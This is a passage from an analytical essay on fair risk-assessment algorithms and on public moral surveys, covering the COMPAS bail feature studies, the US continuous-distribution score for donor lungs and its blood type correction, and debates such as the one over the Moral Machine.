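With three features, there are only eight possible sets to compare. With the nine features in the Florida data, there are 512, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a model on each set. The New York data had 30 features, which would have required more than a billion models, so they kept the 16 most informative and trained 65,536.

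They also tested a faster method that does not try every set of features. It relies on two diminishing effects. A new feature tends to add less accuracy as the set grows, because the features overlap. It also loses no more supporters than it would have lost from a smaller set, because some of its opponents have already rejected the tool. In the example, adding friends' arrests to an empty model loses the approval of persons 1 and 10, but adding it to a model with prior arrests and age loses only person 1.

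Mathematicians call functions with this pattern *submodular* and have fast methods for finding good solutions to them. Accuracy follows the pattern only roughly, so the usual guarantees do not strictly apply. In practice, the fast method found sets almost as good as the best ones. When it was used to find the fairest tool above a minimum accuracy, the resulting tool sometimes fell short, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

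Fairer sets of features made less accurate predictions. The 2016 paper gives these figures for the Florida data:

| Model | Accuracy | People who accept every feature |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 55.6% | 100% |
| Prior offences only | 63.0% | 95% |
| Most accurate model, with six features including age, gender and race | 68.1% | 12% |

Without age, gender and race, the best model was right 64.5% of the time. A model that uses only prior offences makes about five more wrong predictions per 100 defendants than the most accurate model. The method shows this loss of accuracy clearly, but it does not determine how much accuracy a court should give up. Someone still has to choose the minimum share of people who must accept the tool.

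As the researchers relaxed the requirement, the most accurate acceptable model lost some features as well as gaining others. At first it used prior offences, and then it added other widely accepted features, such as the degree of the charge. When the researchers allowed up to 55% of respondents to object to at least one feature, the model gained age and lost several of the earlier features. The limit applies to the whole set, so including an informative but unpopular feature can mean removing others. A court that approved features one by one could therefore miss the best combination.

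The New York models predicted whether someone the police had stopped was carrying an illegal weapon. People found it fairer to use suspicion of a violent crime than "acting furtively", and least fair to use sex or race. The loss of accuracy was even clearer in New York than in Florida.

### Why outcomes became fairer too

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also compared the models' error rates for white and non-white people. They added the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates, which gives 0 if the groups have equal error rates and 2 at worst. In both datasets, the models with high process fairness also had small gaps.

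They found that this happened because the features most people accepted had little statistical connection with race, so removing the unpopular features also removed much of the information that separated the groups. They warn that this might not happen elsewhere. Low accuracy may also explain part of the result, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gap between the groups.

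A small gap in error rates did not mean that people accepted a model's features. The most accurate Florida model had a gap of 0.23, which the researchers considered good, but only 12% of people accepted all its features. A developer who aims only for equal error rates may therefore build a tool whose inputs most people reject.

### Whose answers count as mistakes

In their 2018 study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues removed fewer than 5% of respondents for giving "anomalous" answers. These respondents had called a feature unfair at first but fair if it increased disparity, or fair at first but unfair if it improved accuracy.

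The researchers removed people who judged a feature less fair if it made predictions more accurate. Many of these people were probably careless, but someone could sensibly accept a defendant's age as a minor consideration and object if it largely determined the predictions. By removing them, the researchers assumed that greater accuracy can never make a feature less fair, a moral claim that the survey could have tested.

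The 2016 paper kept these respondents, and its results show that there were some. Acceptance of prior offences fell from 95% to 93% when people considered a gain in accuracy, so some of them must have turned against the feature. A group this small would rarely change a decision, but researchers could ask a few of its members what they meant.

### Keeping the features and equalising the results

*A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-dependent Mathematical Formulations of Fairness* (Yaghini, Heidari and Krause, 2019) instead uses people's moral judgments to set a condition on a tool's results, and lets the tool keep all its features.

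The condition comes from economists' work on *equality of opportunity*. It divides what is known about a person into *desert*, which can justify a better or worse result, and *circumstances*, which cannot. People with the same desert should have the same chances whatever their circumstances. Suppose charges and prior offences determine desert, and race is a circumstance. If a tool recommends release for 80% of white defendants with a certain record, it should recommend release for 80% of black defendants with an equivalent record.

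To find out what belongs in each category, Yaghini and colleagues asked 99 crowdworkers 55 questions each about a hypothetical tool for predicting reoffending. In five questions, the workers judged whether it was acceptable for an attribute to affect the decision. In another 25, they saw pairs of defendants and chose who deserved more leniency. In the last 25, they chose who would benefit more from the algorithm's decision.

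The researchers used a majority vote to decide which attributes were circumstances. Race and gender were, while age, the seriousness of the charge and prior offences were not. They then estimated each person's weights for desert from the paired comparisons and averaged them. A negative weight means that the attribute makes a defendant less deserving of leniency:

| Attribute | Average weight |
|---|---|
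| The charge is a felony | −0.46 |
| The defendant reoffends within two years | −0.41 |
| Prior offences | −0.25 |
| The defendant is male | −0.19 |
| The defendant is not white | 0.11 |
| The defendant is under 25 | 0.13 |

The majority vote holds that race and gender should not affect the decision, which conflicts with the average weights, where women and non-white defendants deserve more leniency. A minority with strong views may have moved the average, or people may judge differently when they compare two defendants than when they consider a general rule. Liberal participants gave race an average weight of 0.16, while conservatives gave it only 0.01.

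Yaghini and colleagues also tried a second method, which looks for one set of weights close to everyone's. The results were broadly similar, but this method weighted prior offences much more heavily because most participants agreed that they mattered. The choice of method changed the answer in real data as well as in invented examples.

A court that wants to apply these weights cannot know, when it decides a case, whether the defendant will reoffend. Researchers could use the reoffending part of the score to review past decisions, but a judge could not use it to make new ones.

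Like the separate cut-offs that Kleinberg and colleagues favour, this method may satisfy someone who objects only to racial disparity, but not someone who thinks it is wrong to judge defendants by their friends' conduct.

### Proxies

Removing a feature does not always remove the information in it. A *proxy* is a feature that lets a model partly reconstruct another one. A model that is not given race can still pick up some of the effects of race from a defendant's neighbourhood if people of different races tend to live in different places.

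The earlier example of the heavily policed district shows how strong this can be. Defendants with arrested friends missed more hearings than others (24% against 16%) only because more of them lived in the district. Suppose the public rejects the use of friends' arrests, and developers build a model that uses only the district. It will still give the two groups average risks of 24% and 16%, the same averages as a model that used only friends' arrests.

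Whether this is a problem depends on why people objected. If they thought it wrong to judge a defendant by his friends, the new model is an improvement, because two neighbours get the same score whoever their friends are. But if they objected because people with arrested friends would fare worse as a group, the new model doesn't help, because that group fares as badly as before.

Developers can look for proxies by trying to predict each rejected feature from the accepted ones. If the accepted features predict friends' arrests well, for example, developers should tell respondents and ask them again. A respondent who accepts the use of a defendant's district may change her mind when she learns how much it reveals about his friends.

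### Why fair inputs are not enough

Some researchers object that a list of inputs cannot show whether a process is fair. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, argue that fairness depends on how a model uses its features. They also point out that surveys are expensive, that each new task needs a new survey, and that the answers may vary between populations.

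One proposed test needs no survey. It pairs 100 people from one group with similar people from another and calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction. If the pattern of contributions differs significantly between the groups, the model fails the test.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Huang and Yao (2024) trained a model on COMPAS data with race as one of its features. The model easily passed the test, although the share of people it predicted would reoffend differed by 24 percentage points between African Americans and others. They concluded that a model can use an unfair feature and still have a fair process.

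That conclusion depends on their definition, which requires only that a model treat similar people from different groups alike. A tool that counted friends' arrests against every defendant equally could pass, although most of the bail respondents called that feature unfair. Passing also means only that the test found no clear difference in 100 pairs. The test is a useful addition to a survey, but it does not measure which features people consider unfair.

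Their underlying point is still a good one, as age shows. Most participants in the study by Yaghini and colleagues thought age could affect the decision, and on average they favoured leniency for defendants under 25. Some explained that young people have less control over their choices. COMPAS tends to do the opposite, since Coston found that its scores were usually higher for people under 25. Someone who approves of "using age" may therefore have leniency for young defendants in mind, while the tool treats youth as a sign of higher risk.

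Researchers could prevent this misunderstanding by stating the direction in the question: "Is it fair for the program to give younger defendants a higher risk score?" People would have to separately judge parts of the process that are not features, such as whether a defendant can correct an error in his file or whether a judge can overrule the score. Many of the German respondents did this when they said that a human should make the final decision.

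## A working case: the points system for donor lungs in the United States

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for which patient is offered a donor's lungs first. Since March 2023 it has ranked patients by a score that resembles the two-step proposal, in that clinical data determine how a patient rates on each attribute and value judgments determine how many points the attribute is worth. None of the bail studies changed a real system, so the lung score is a useful test of what happens when an institution tries to separate facts from values in this way.

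### How the score works

Under the old policy, the OPTN sorted patients into 36 categories, mainly by their distance from the donor hospital, and offered the lungs to one category at a time. Even a gravely ill patient 251 nautical miles away came after everyone within 250. Within most categories, patients were ranked by a lung allocation score, which combined estimates of how long they would live with and without a transplant.

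The new policy replaced the categories with a single sum. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, give the formula, which in shortened form is

score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₉R₉

Each R is the patient's rating on one attribute, from 0% to 100%. Each W is that attribute's weight in points, and the nine weights add up to 100. Waiting-list survival, which measures urgency, has a weight of 25, so a patient with a rating of 75.608% gets 18.9 points for it.

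### The weights hidden in the old policy

The network also wanted to know what weights its old policy implied. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, worked them out from the rankings. *Revealed preference analysis* infers what people value from the choices they make. Here the choices came from a computer program that applied the policy. The researchers took 6,466 ranked lists for lungs from adult donors, with an average of 402 patients on each, and looked for the weighted sum that best reproduced the order:

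score = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × distance + 1.008 × blood type − 1.601 × child

"Blood type" is 1 if the patient's type is identical to the donor's and −1 if it is not. "Child" is 1 for patients under 12 and 0 for everyone else. To compare the attributes, the researchers calculated the largest difference that each could make:

| Attribute | Largest difference in score | Share of the total |
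|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30.9 | 81% |
| Medical priority | 3.8 | 10% |
| Blood type | 2.0 | 5% |
| Age | 1.6 | 4% |

The 81% share for distance depends on the range of distances in the data, which went up to 4,415 nautical miles. Surgeons rarely transplant lungs from more than 3,000 miles away. If the range had stopped at 1,000 miles, the share would have been 48% under the same policy. An exchange rate is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the range. For example, 25 extra points on the old lung allocation score were worth 143 nautical miles.

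The formula also only approximates the real policy. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the policy's rankings, but the policy ignored distance between patients in the same zone and put it above everything else for patients in different zones. Stewart and colleagues warned that the weights might not be the ones policymakers had intended. For instance, the 4% for age counted against young children, because older patients had priority for adult donors' lungs.

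### The 2020 survey

To find out what weights people wanted, the network used the *analytic hierarchy process*. Respondents compare two attributes at a time and rate from 1 to 9 how much more important one is than the other. A calculation then turns the comparisons into weights.

Suppose that a respondent thinks urgency is twice as important as survival after the transplant and four times as important as efficiency, and that survival is three times as important as efficiency. Each row of the table compares one attribute with all three:

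| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, and each weight is that mean's share of the total. The respondent's first and third answers imply that urgency is six times as important as efficiency, not four, so the method produces weights that are a compromise between her slightly inconsistent answers.

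The real exercise had six attributes and therefore 15 pairs. It ran from August to October 2020, and 196 people took part. The OPTN (2020) reported in its summary of a committee meeting on 15 October that 44% of them worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient category, which included patients' relatives, living donors and donor families. Another 9% worked for organisations that recover donor organs. Only 5%, or about ten people, were in the category "general public/other".

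The sample was weak in other ways. Of the 57 people in the patient group, only about ten were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff told the committee that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. That is a reasonable defence of a consultation, but results from such a sample can't represent the views of the country.

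Most groups, including patients and hospital staff, tended to rank children and survival after the transplant near the top, with urgency in the middle. They generally ranked efficiency and priority for past organ donors at the bottom. Organ recovery staff gave these two criteria more importance than other groups did, and ranked patients who are biologically hard to match last. The committee thought this might be because recovery staff deal with the logistics and know the kidney system, which already gives past donors priority.

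The committee members had also done the exercise, and they gave urgency more weight than the other respondents did. Of the total weight on urgency and survival after the transplant, the committee put about 75% on urgency. The share was 67% under the old policy, and no other group of respondents put more than 56% on it.

Part of this disagreement was probably about what the question meant. The exercise defined survival as living for one year, which most recipients do, but many respondents commented on living longer than that. Committee members said they had used the one-year definition and would have answered differently about long-term survival.

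The exercise also left out amounts. Respondents said whether urgency mattered more than efficiency without learning how many days or miles were at stake. In a meeting on 21 October, staff showed the committee what the answers implied, as the OPTN (2020) recorded:

| | Old policy | Committee's answers | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nautical miles that offset one day less of expected survival on the waiting list | 1.2 | 47 | 27 |
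| Days of survival after a transplant that offset one day less on the waiting list | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

One member found the distances unsettling and said their answers would have been different with numbers attached. Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, similar to the conjoint design described earlier, but decided that such experiments work less well with patients. The easier format got patients to take part, but it produced weights that even an expert did not recognise as their own.

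### From the survey to the final weights

The committee used the survey as a starting point and asked for simulations of what different weights would do. It began with four sets:

| Attribute | Urgency counts double | Urgency and survival equal | More weight on distance | More weight on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 28% | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| Survival after transplant | 14% | 21% | 14% | 14% |
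| Candidate biology | 17% | 17% | 11% | 40% |
| Under 18 | 31% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Placement efficiency | 6% | 6% | 40% | 11% |

"Candidate biology" covers blood type, height and antibodies, all of which can make it hard to find a suitable donor. Miller and Alcorn describe the first two sets as closest to the preferences in the exercise.

In a second round, the committee fixed the weights for biology at 15%, children at 20% and prior donors at 5%. It varied the weight on efficiency (10%, 15% or 20%) and whether urgency counted the same as survival after the transplant or about twice as much. All six versions did much better than the old policy, which led to 435 deaths on the waiting list in the simulation. With 10% on efficiency, there were 260 deaths if urgency and survival counted equally and 231 if urgency counted about twice as much.

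The committee nevertheless chose equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after the transplant. The simulation could estimate deaths in both periods, but adding them together was a moral choice, since someone could reasonably care more about the patients who die waiting.

The final weights stayed close to the survey in most respects:

| Attribute | Survey | Adopted | Main reason |
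|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | About 25% | 25% | Best combined survival in the simulations |
| Survival after transplant | About 25% | 25% | The same |
| Under 18 | 20–22% | 20% | More weight barely improved children's access |
| Prior living donor | About 12% | 5% | Such patients rarely need lungs, and the points would have to come from other attributes |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% | Fewer deaths than with 15% or 20% |

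Biology received the remaining 15%, split equally among blood type, height and antibodies. An analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had suggested that a higher weight on biology could leave patients with blood types A and AB, who are easier to match, worse off than those with types O and B.

The largest departure from the survey was on prior donors. In an informal poll in October 2020, 10 of 15 committee members wanted to give them no priority. One asked why donating an organ should count for more than adopting a child. The final weight of 5% lies between no priority and the survey's 12%.

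The survey influenced the definition of one property as well as its weight. Respondents had said that one year was too short a period for measuring survival, so the committee asked whether anyone could predict survival over five years. Some members had doubted it, but an analysis found that five-year predictions were about as reliable as one-year ones, and the committee adopted them.

### The blood type mistake

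The network's board approved the policy unanimously in December 2021, and it took effect on 9 March 2023. Within months, doctors noticed a growing queue of patients with blood type O.

Type O patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old policy generally protected type O patients by offering lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor. The new policy instead gave them a very small number of extra points. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that transplants for type O patients fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after, while transplants for every other blood type rose. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list but received only 35% of the transplants.

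The simulations had predicted the opposite. Analysts later found that the program had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the predicted type O transplants could not have happened. In 2021 the committee had considered giving blood type more weight, but the faulty predictions suggested that this would give type O patients too much priority.

The low points came from the rating scale. If *x* is the share of donors a patient cannot accept, the rating was

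rating = (100ˣ − 1) / 99

This curve stays low until *x* is close to 1, so it mostly helps patients who can accept hardly any donors. A type O patient cannot accept about half of donors, which gives a rating of only 9.1%. With a weight of 5, that is less than half a point. In September 2023 the network stretched the scale so that type O patients would get the full 5 points:

| Patient's blood type | Donors the patient cannot accept | Points at launch | Points after the correction |
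|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.46 | 5.00 |
| B | 38% | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| A | 14% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The original error was therefore factual, and the committee corrected it by changing the ratings and leaving the weight at 5. But only the product of the weight and the rating affects a patient's score, so the correction does not mean that the weight was right and the ratings wrong. With the old ratings, a weight of 55 would also have given type O patients 5 points.

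The choice of curve was also partly moral, because someone had to decide how much help a patient who can accept half of all donors should get compared with one who can accept almost none. Using a common curve moved this ethical choice into the ratings, where survey participants had no say in it. Miller and Alcorn had written that a common curve would instead move the question away from "an ethical conversation" and towards medical criteria. In 2023 the committee narrowed the options to six scales, which gave type O patients between 0.83 and 5 points, and considered their effects on access, deaths and travel.

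The scale for urgency has the same feature. A patient expected to live for half of the coming year without a transplant gets 4.2 of the 25 points, whereas a straight line would give 12.5. The committee's reason for choosing a curve is a good one, but it is a judgment about fairness: losing a day matters more to someone who has four left than to someone who has a hundred.

### What the correction achieved

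Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% after the correction but was still the lowest of any blood type. They also estimated that if the corrected points had applied from the start, type O patients would have received 58 more transplants and had about five fewer deaths over about six and a half months. Patients with types A and B would have had about five more deaths, so total deaths would have stayed at about 105.

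By this estimate, the correction changed which patients died but not the total number of deaths. Data could show that type O patients were doing worse than the policy intended, but only a view about fairness could justify helping them at other patients' expense.

Estimates of the harm vary. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the network calculated that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in the first three months, while a team at the University of Colorado put the loss from the error at 138 transplants.

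The new system did better overall. Lung transplants rose by 11.2% in the network's six-month review, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax, though a simple comparison over time can't show how much of this was due to the score. Lungs also travelled much farther. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* gives the median distance as 193 nautical miles under the old policy, 379 under the new one and 417 in the first three months after the blood type correction.

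### The board overrules the committee

The longer distances contributed to the next dispute. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that organisations were increasingly offering lungs out of ranked order. The increase had coincided with the new system. In November the board raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure, hoping that simpler logistics would lead organisations to follow the list. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) shows that the board cut every other weight in proportion, so urgency fell from 25 points to 23.61.

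The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. No new survey of values or public comment period preceded it. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the decision.

The weight rose by half, but the penalty for distance rose by more in some cases because the board also replaced the rating scale for distance. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than an otherwise identical patient 400 nautical miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points, which is about seven times as large and more than a third of all the points available for urgency.

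The directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington objected to the change in comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They included Erika Lease, who had chaired the lung committee during the 2020 survey. They cited an analysis which found that the change would reduce the supply of suitable donors in every region and more than double the gap between the best and worst placed hospitals. Another commenter criticised the change at first but later favoured it, because he thought it might discourage hospitals from keeping patients on the list until they were extremely ill, which could save more years of life in the long run.

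Out-of-order offers had already held up plans for similar scores for other organs. The kidney and pancreas committees had chosen attributes, drafted rating scales, collected public input and prepared a first request for simulations. The liver committee was still developing its score in June 2025. In July, its chair announced that HRSA had ordered a pause (OPTN, 2025), and members worried about losing momentum. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the pause would last until the network had dealt with out-of-order offers. In March 2026, the group working on that problem was only beginning to plan how to carry out its recommendations.

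### Why prediction tools are a harder case

The lung score shows that an institution can keep ratings separate from weights, publish both and use them to make decisions about people's lives. The written formula made disputes easier to trace. Analysts found the blood type error within months, and critics of the 2026 change could calculate how much it would disadvantage their patients. But a committee still had to decide which attributes to include, how to draw the curves and how far to follow the survey, and a board could overrule it.

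Bail would be harder, partly because courts would have to rely on arrests as a stand-in for crime, whereas hospitals record deaths reliably. The lung score also consists mostly of aims that people share. Respondents may disagree about how much urgency should count, but few would call it wrong to consider urgency at all, while many say it is wrong to consider the arrests of a defendant's friends.

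The analytic hierarchy process cannot record that objection. Its scale stops at 9 to 1, so every attribute gets some weight. Even if a respondent rates five attributes as equally important and each of them as nine times as important as the sixth, the sixth gets about 2% of the weight. Respondents therefore could not use their comparisons to call for dropping the priority for past donors, as committee members could in a meeting.

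The survey also didn't ask about the information behind the ratings. The network predicts how long patients will live from their age, diagnosis, kidney function, how far they can walk in six minutes and other data. Analysts told the committee that age was the strongest predictor of survival after a transplant. A respondent who gave survival a high weight was therefore also favouring younger adults over older ones, whether or not she thought that fair. To find out, the network would have had to ask whether it was fair to use each piece of information in the prediction, as the bail researchers did about COMPAS.

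## Whether survey answers should settle a moral question

The committee that set the weights for donor lungs started from its survey results and departed from them when it saw a reason to. The two-step proposal would give the public more authority, because the survey would supply the moral weights. Whether survey answers deserve that authority depends partly on what the court wants them for.

### Three roles for a survey result

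Two-thirds of the crowdworkers in the bail survey called it unfair to use the criminal history of family and friends. A court could treat that finding in three ways:

| Role | What the finding gives the court | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of what is right | A reason to suspect that using the feature is wrong | Signs that the answers come from prejudice or misunderstanding |
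| Source of democratic legitimacy | A reason to drop the feature even if the judges think it fair | Signs that the public never really made a decision |
| Check on what people will accept | A forecast of protest or distrust if the court keeps the feature | Signs that people will behave differently from what they told the survey |

According to Baderin's *Political Theory, Public Opinion and Real Politics* (2013), the political philosopher Adam Swift identified these three possible reasons for philosophers to study public opinion. He also identified a fourth, more radical reason, which is that public opinion itself makes something just.

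The bail researchers, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, seem to give people's opinions two roles in their work on choosing sets of features. They wrote that these opinions supply "missing background knowledge" about a feature, which sounds like treating them as evidence. They also wrote that the opinions reflect a social consensus on which features are desirable, which sounds more like treating them as a source of legitimacy.

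### From "people think it fair" to "it is fair"

The most basic objection is that people can be wrong about fairness. If majority opinion made a feature fair, using juvenile records would become fair once support passed 50%, and anyone who said the majority was mistaken would be contradicting themselves. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues avoid this view when they deny that their respondents' shared way of reasoning is "objectively true".

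On a more careful version, fairness depends on what people would think under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts. The two-step proposal resembles this version, since it works out which verdicts people's weights would produce if data corrected their beliefs. But people can know all the facts about a practice and still be wrong to approve of it. Baderin argues that the philosophers David Miller and Michael Walzer, who tie justice to shared attitudes, fail to explain how a theory that does so can still criticise what a society believes.

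Supporters of the proposal can make the weaker claim that people's judgments are evidence about fairness, though such evidence can mislead. Many moral philosophers already treat judgments this way. In a method called *reflective equilibrium*, they compare general principles with judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together.

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) used a survey to supply the moral judgments. Most of their respondents were young applicants to the Hebrew University. In one problem, Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and each wants only to get as much of a certain vitamin as possible. Jones's body absorbs 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's absorbs 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

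Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados yields the most vitamin in total, 1,800 milligrams, of which Jones gets 1,200 and Smith 600. Giving Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else yields 800 milligrams each. Among respondents, 82% chose the division that gave equal amounts of vitamin, and 2% chose the one with the larger total.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's number, or kept the numbers and changed what they measured:

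| What the numbers measured | Jones's number per grapefruit | Smith's number per fruit | Chose equal benefit | Chose the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin that each man absorbs (mg) | 100 | 50 | 82% | 2% |
| The same | 100 | 20 | 82% | 3% |
| The same | 100 | 9.1 | 38% | 12% |
| Highest price that each man would pay (cents per pound) | 100 | 50 | 28% | 35% |
| The same | 100 | 20 | 6% | 47% |
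| Vitamin that each man believes the fruit contains (mg) | 100 | 50 | 51% | 7% |

Respondents wanted to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, up to a point, but few wanted to compensate him for caring less about fruit. Many of the standard theories of fair division use only the numbers, so they would treat the first and fourth rows alike. These answers are therefore evidence against those theories. Yaari and Bar-Hillel concluded that a satisfactory theory would need "considerable detail and finesse".

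A weighted sum of a feature's properties could fail in the same way. If friends' arrests and missed court dates both scored 5 for relevance, the rule would add the same amount for each, even if people cared why each one predicted missed hearings.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues name Yaari and Bar-Hillel's work as their inspiration but use survey answers differently. Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested existing theories against the answers and accepted that a good enough theory could eventually overrule some answers. By contrast, a regression estimates its weights from all the answers and cannot reject one for being morally mistaken. Survey answers can count as evidence only if someone can set some of them aside and explain why.

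Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, suggests that the public judge particular cases while philosophers propose principles and do the revising. Her main reason for asking the public is that philosophers' judgments about cases may be influenced by the principles they already hold. A philosopher who has spent years arguing that people should answer only for their choices will probably object to the use of friends' arrests, whatever their initial reaction would have been. The bail survey suits this approach because it asked about particular features, but the weights estimated from the answers would be only a first draft of the principle.

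Researchers would also need to find out what people mean by "fair". According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Swift warned in 1999 that judgments about who should get what may rest on considerations other than justice. A respondent might call it fair to count prior offences because she wants safer streets. If a court treated her answer as evidence about fairness and then considered public safety separately, it would count safety twice.

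### When the majority is wrong

In 1958 a Gallup poll found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. A rule based on those answers would have reproduced the respondents' prejudice, however well the researchers drew the sample and worded the question.

Using data to settle the facts removes some of the effects of prejudice. If respondents exaggerate how often members of a minority miss their hearings, data will replace their estimates. But data do not correct the moral weights. If a court dropped the two properties related to discrimination because their weights in the bail survey were not significant, its rule would ignore harm to minorities.

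Self-interest can affect the weights too. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe a study of an algorithm that decided which crowdworkers received a qualification. Workers thought the algorithm less fair when it turned them down. Most people who answer a bail survey will never have a COMPAS score, so they may give too little weight to harms to defendants.

If a court uses the survey as evidence, it can discount answers that come from prejudice, and researchers can test for that prejudice. They could tell half the respondents that a feature was more common among white defendants and the other half that it was more common among black defendants, keeping everything else the same. If the second group found the feature fairer to use, the court would have good reason not to trust those answers.

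The objection is harder to answer if the survey is supposed to provide democratic legitimacy, because a prejudiced person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. Most democracies deal with this by protecting some rights from ordinary majorities, and a court could protect some of the weights in the same way.

A survey can predict what people will accept just as well when their answers reflect prejudice. The 1958 poll was probably a good guide to how many people would object to interracial marriage, but it did not give anyone a good reason to ban such marriages.

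### The dispute over the Moral Machine

Critics have debated these questions most fully in the case of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should kill. Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that participants strongly preferred to save larger groups and younger people. Participants also preferred to save people of higher social status, such as an executive over a homeless person. But a year earlier, a German government commission had said that a car in an unavoidable accident must not choose between people by age, gender or other personal features.

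Bigman and Gray objected in *Nature* in 2020 that the experiment had forced people to discriminate. When they added an option to treat both sides equally, most people chose it for features such as gender and social status. The original answers showed whom people would save if they had to choose by status, but not whether they wanted status to affect a car's choice at all.

In *The Dark Side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021), Etienne criticised the whole approach, including the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the data. He also complained that the experiment had narrowed the moral debate about self-driving cars to one kind of dilemma.

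Awad and colleagues argued that policy makers should know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to use cars programmed with ethical rules they reject. They did not say that the majority's view should decide those rules. A government could forbid programming cars to favour children, for example, but it would need a strong explanation ready for when a car killed a child. This defence uses the survey only to predict what people will accept.

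Even for that purpose, Bigman and Gray's criticism matters. Someone who chose the executive when forced to pick might be happy with a car that ignores status, so the forced choices could make the public look more hostile to equal treatment than it is. The criticism is more serious for a system like Noothigattu and colleagues', which would use the answers to decide who dies.

The bail survey avoided the first problem because respondents could call any feature unfair. Etienne's complaint about narrowness applies to it more directly, as respondents judged the program's features but not whether a court should use such a program.

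### Quick answers with nothing at stake

A crowdworker may answer each question about bail in a few seconds and never reconsider it, whereas a philosopher may think about a case for years before trusting her judgment. Survey answers can also change with the wording, and some people will give opinions on issues they know nothing about. Baderin describes an experiment in which about a third of US respondents offered a view on whether to repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist.

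More time does not always lead to different answers. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave their applicants five minutes to answer, but they also gave the problem about the two men's beliefs to 44 economists and economics students, who had several weeks. More than half of this group chose the same division as most of the applicants, and the other answers were spread in a similar way. This is encouraging, but it is only one problem, and the economists also differed from the applicants in training.

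Longer reflection can also lead people to strange conclusions. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children. If everyone followed his advice, humanity would die out. Baum thinks Benatar's views were probably better before he studied the question. Baderin replies to the objection more modestly. She accepts that philosophers may have some advantage in judging cases, but thinks the argument for it is too weak to justify leaving the public out.

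Yaari and Bar-Hillel wanted judgments from "disinterested people", because someone who stands to gain from an answer is a poor judge of whether it is fair. But people with nothing at stake have little reason to imagine the consequences. A court that uses a survey as evidence should want respondents who are impartial and understand what detention does to a person. The court could show them accounts by former detainees and by victims of crime before they answer.

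Lack of reflection is less of a problem for democratic legitimacy, since elections count careless votes too. The larger problem is that survey respondents, unlike voters, don't think they are making a decision. Voters have had a campaign in which to hear the arguments, and they can blame themselves or each other for the result. Nobody told the bail respondents that their answers would bind a court, and the answers didn't bind one. It would be odd to tell a defendant that the public had decided to use his friends' arrests in his bail decision when the people surveyed thought they were helping with a study.

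Baderin makes a related distinction between honouring citizens' decisions and tracking their preferences. She denies that philosophers make their work more democratic by adjusting their principles to fit opinion surveys. In an essay published by the Nuffield Foundation, Swift instead proposes "democratic underlabour", in which philosophers clarify the arguments and leave the decision to citizens. Researchers who estimate moral weights could likewise give their results to a legislature rather than directly to a developer.

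Quick answers may be good enough for predicting what people will accept, because people also react quickly to news reports. But opposition in a survey may have little effect in practice. Most of the bail respondents objected to five of the ten COMPAS features, yet courts in several states use the tool, likely partly because few people know what is in the questionnaire until they are surveyed about it. Baderin similarly argues that public attitudes influence policy in more complicated ways than philosophers tend to assume.

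### How the designers' values return

One attraction of surveys is that developers do not have to impose their own morals on everyone else. Baum argues that they cannot avoid doing so, because they have to answer three questions before they can ask anyone anything:

1. **Standing.** Whose views count?
2. **Measurement.** How will the designers find out what those views are?
3. **Aggregation.** How will they combine the views into one?

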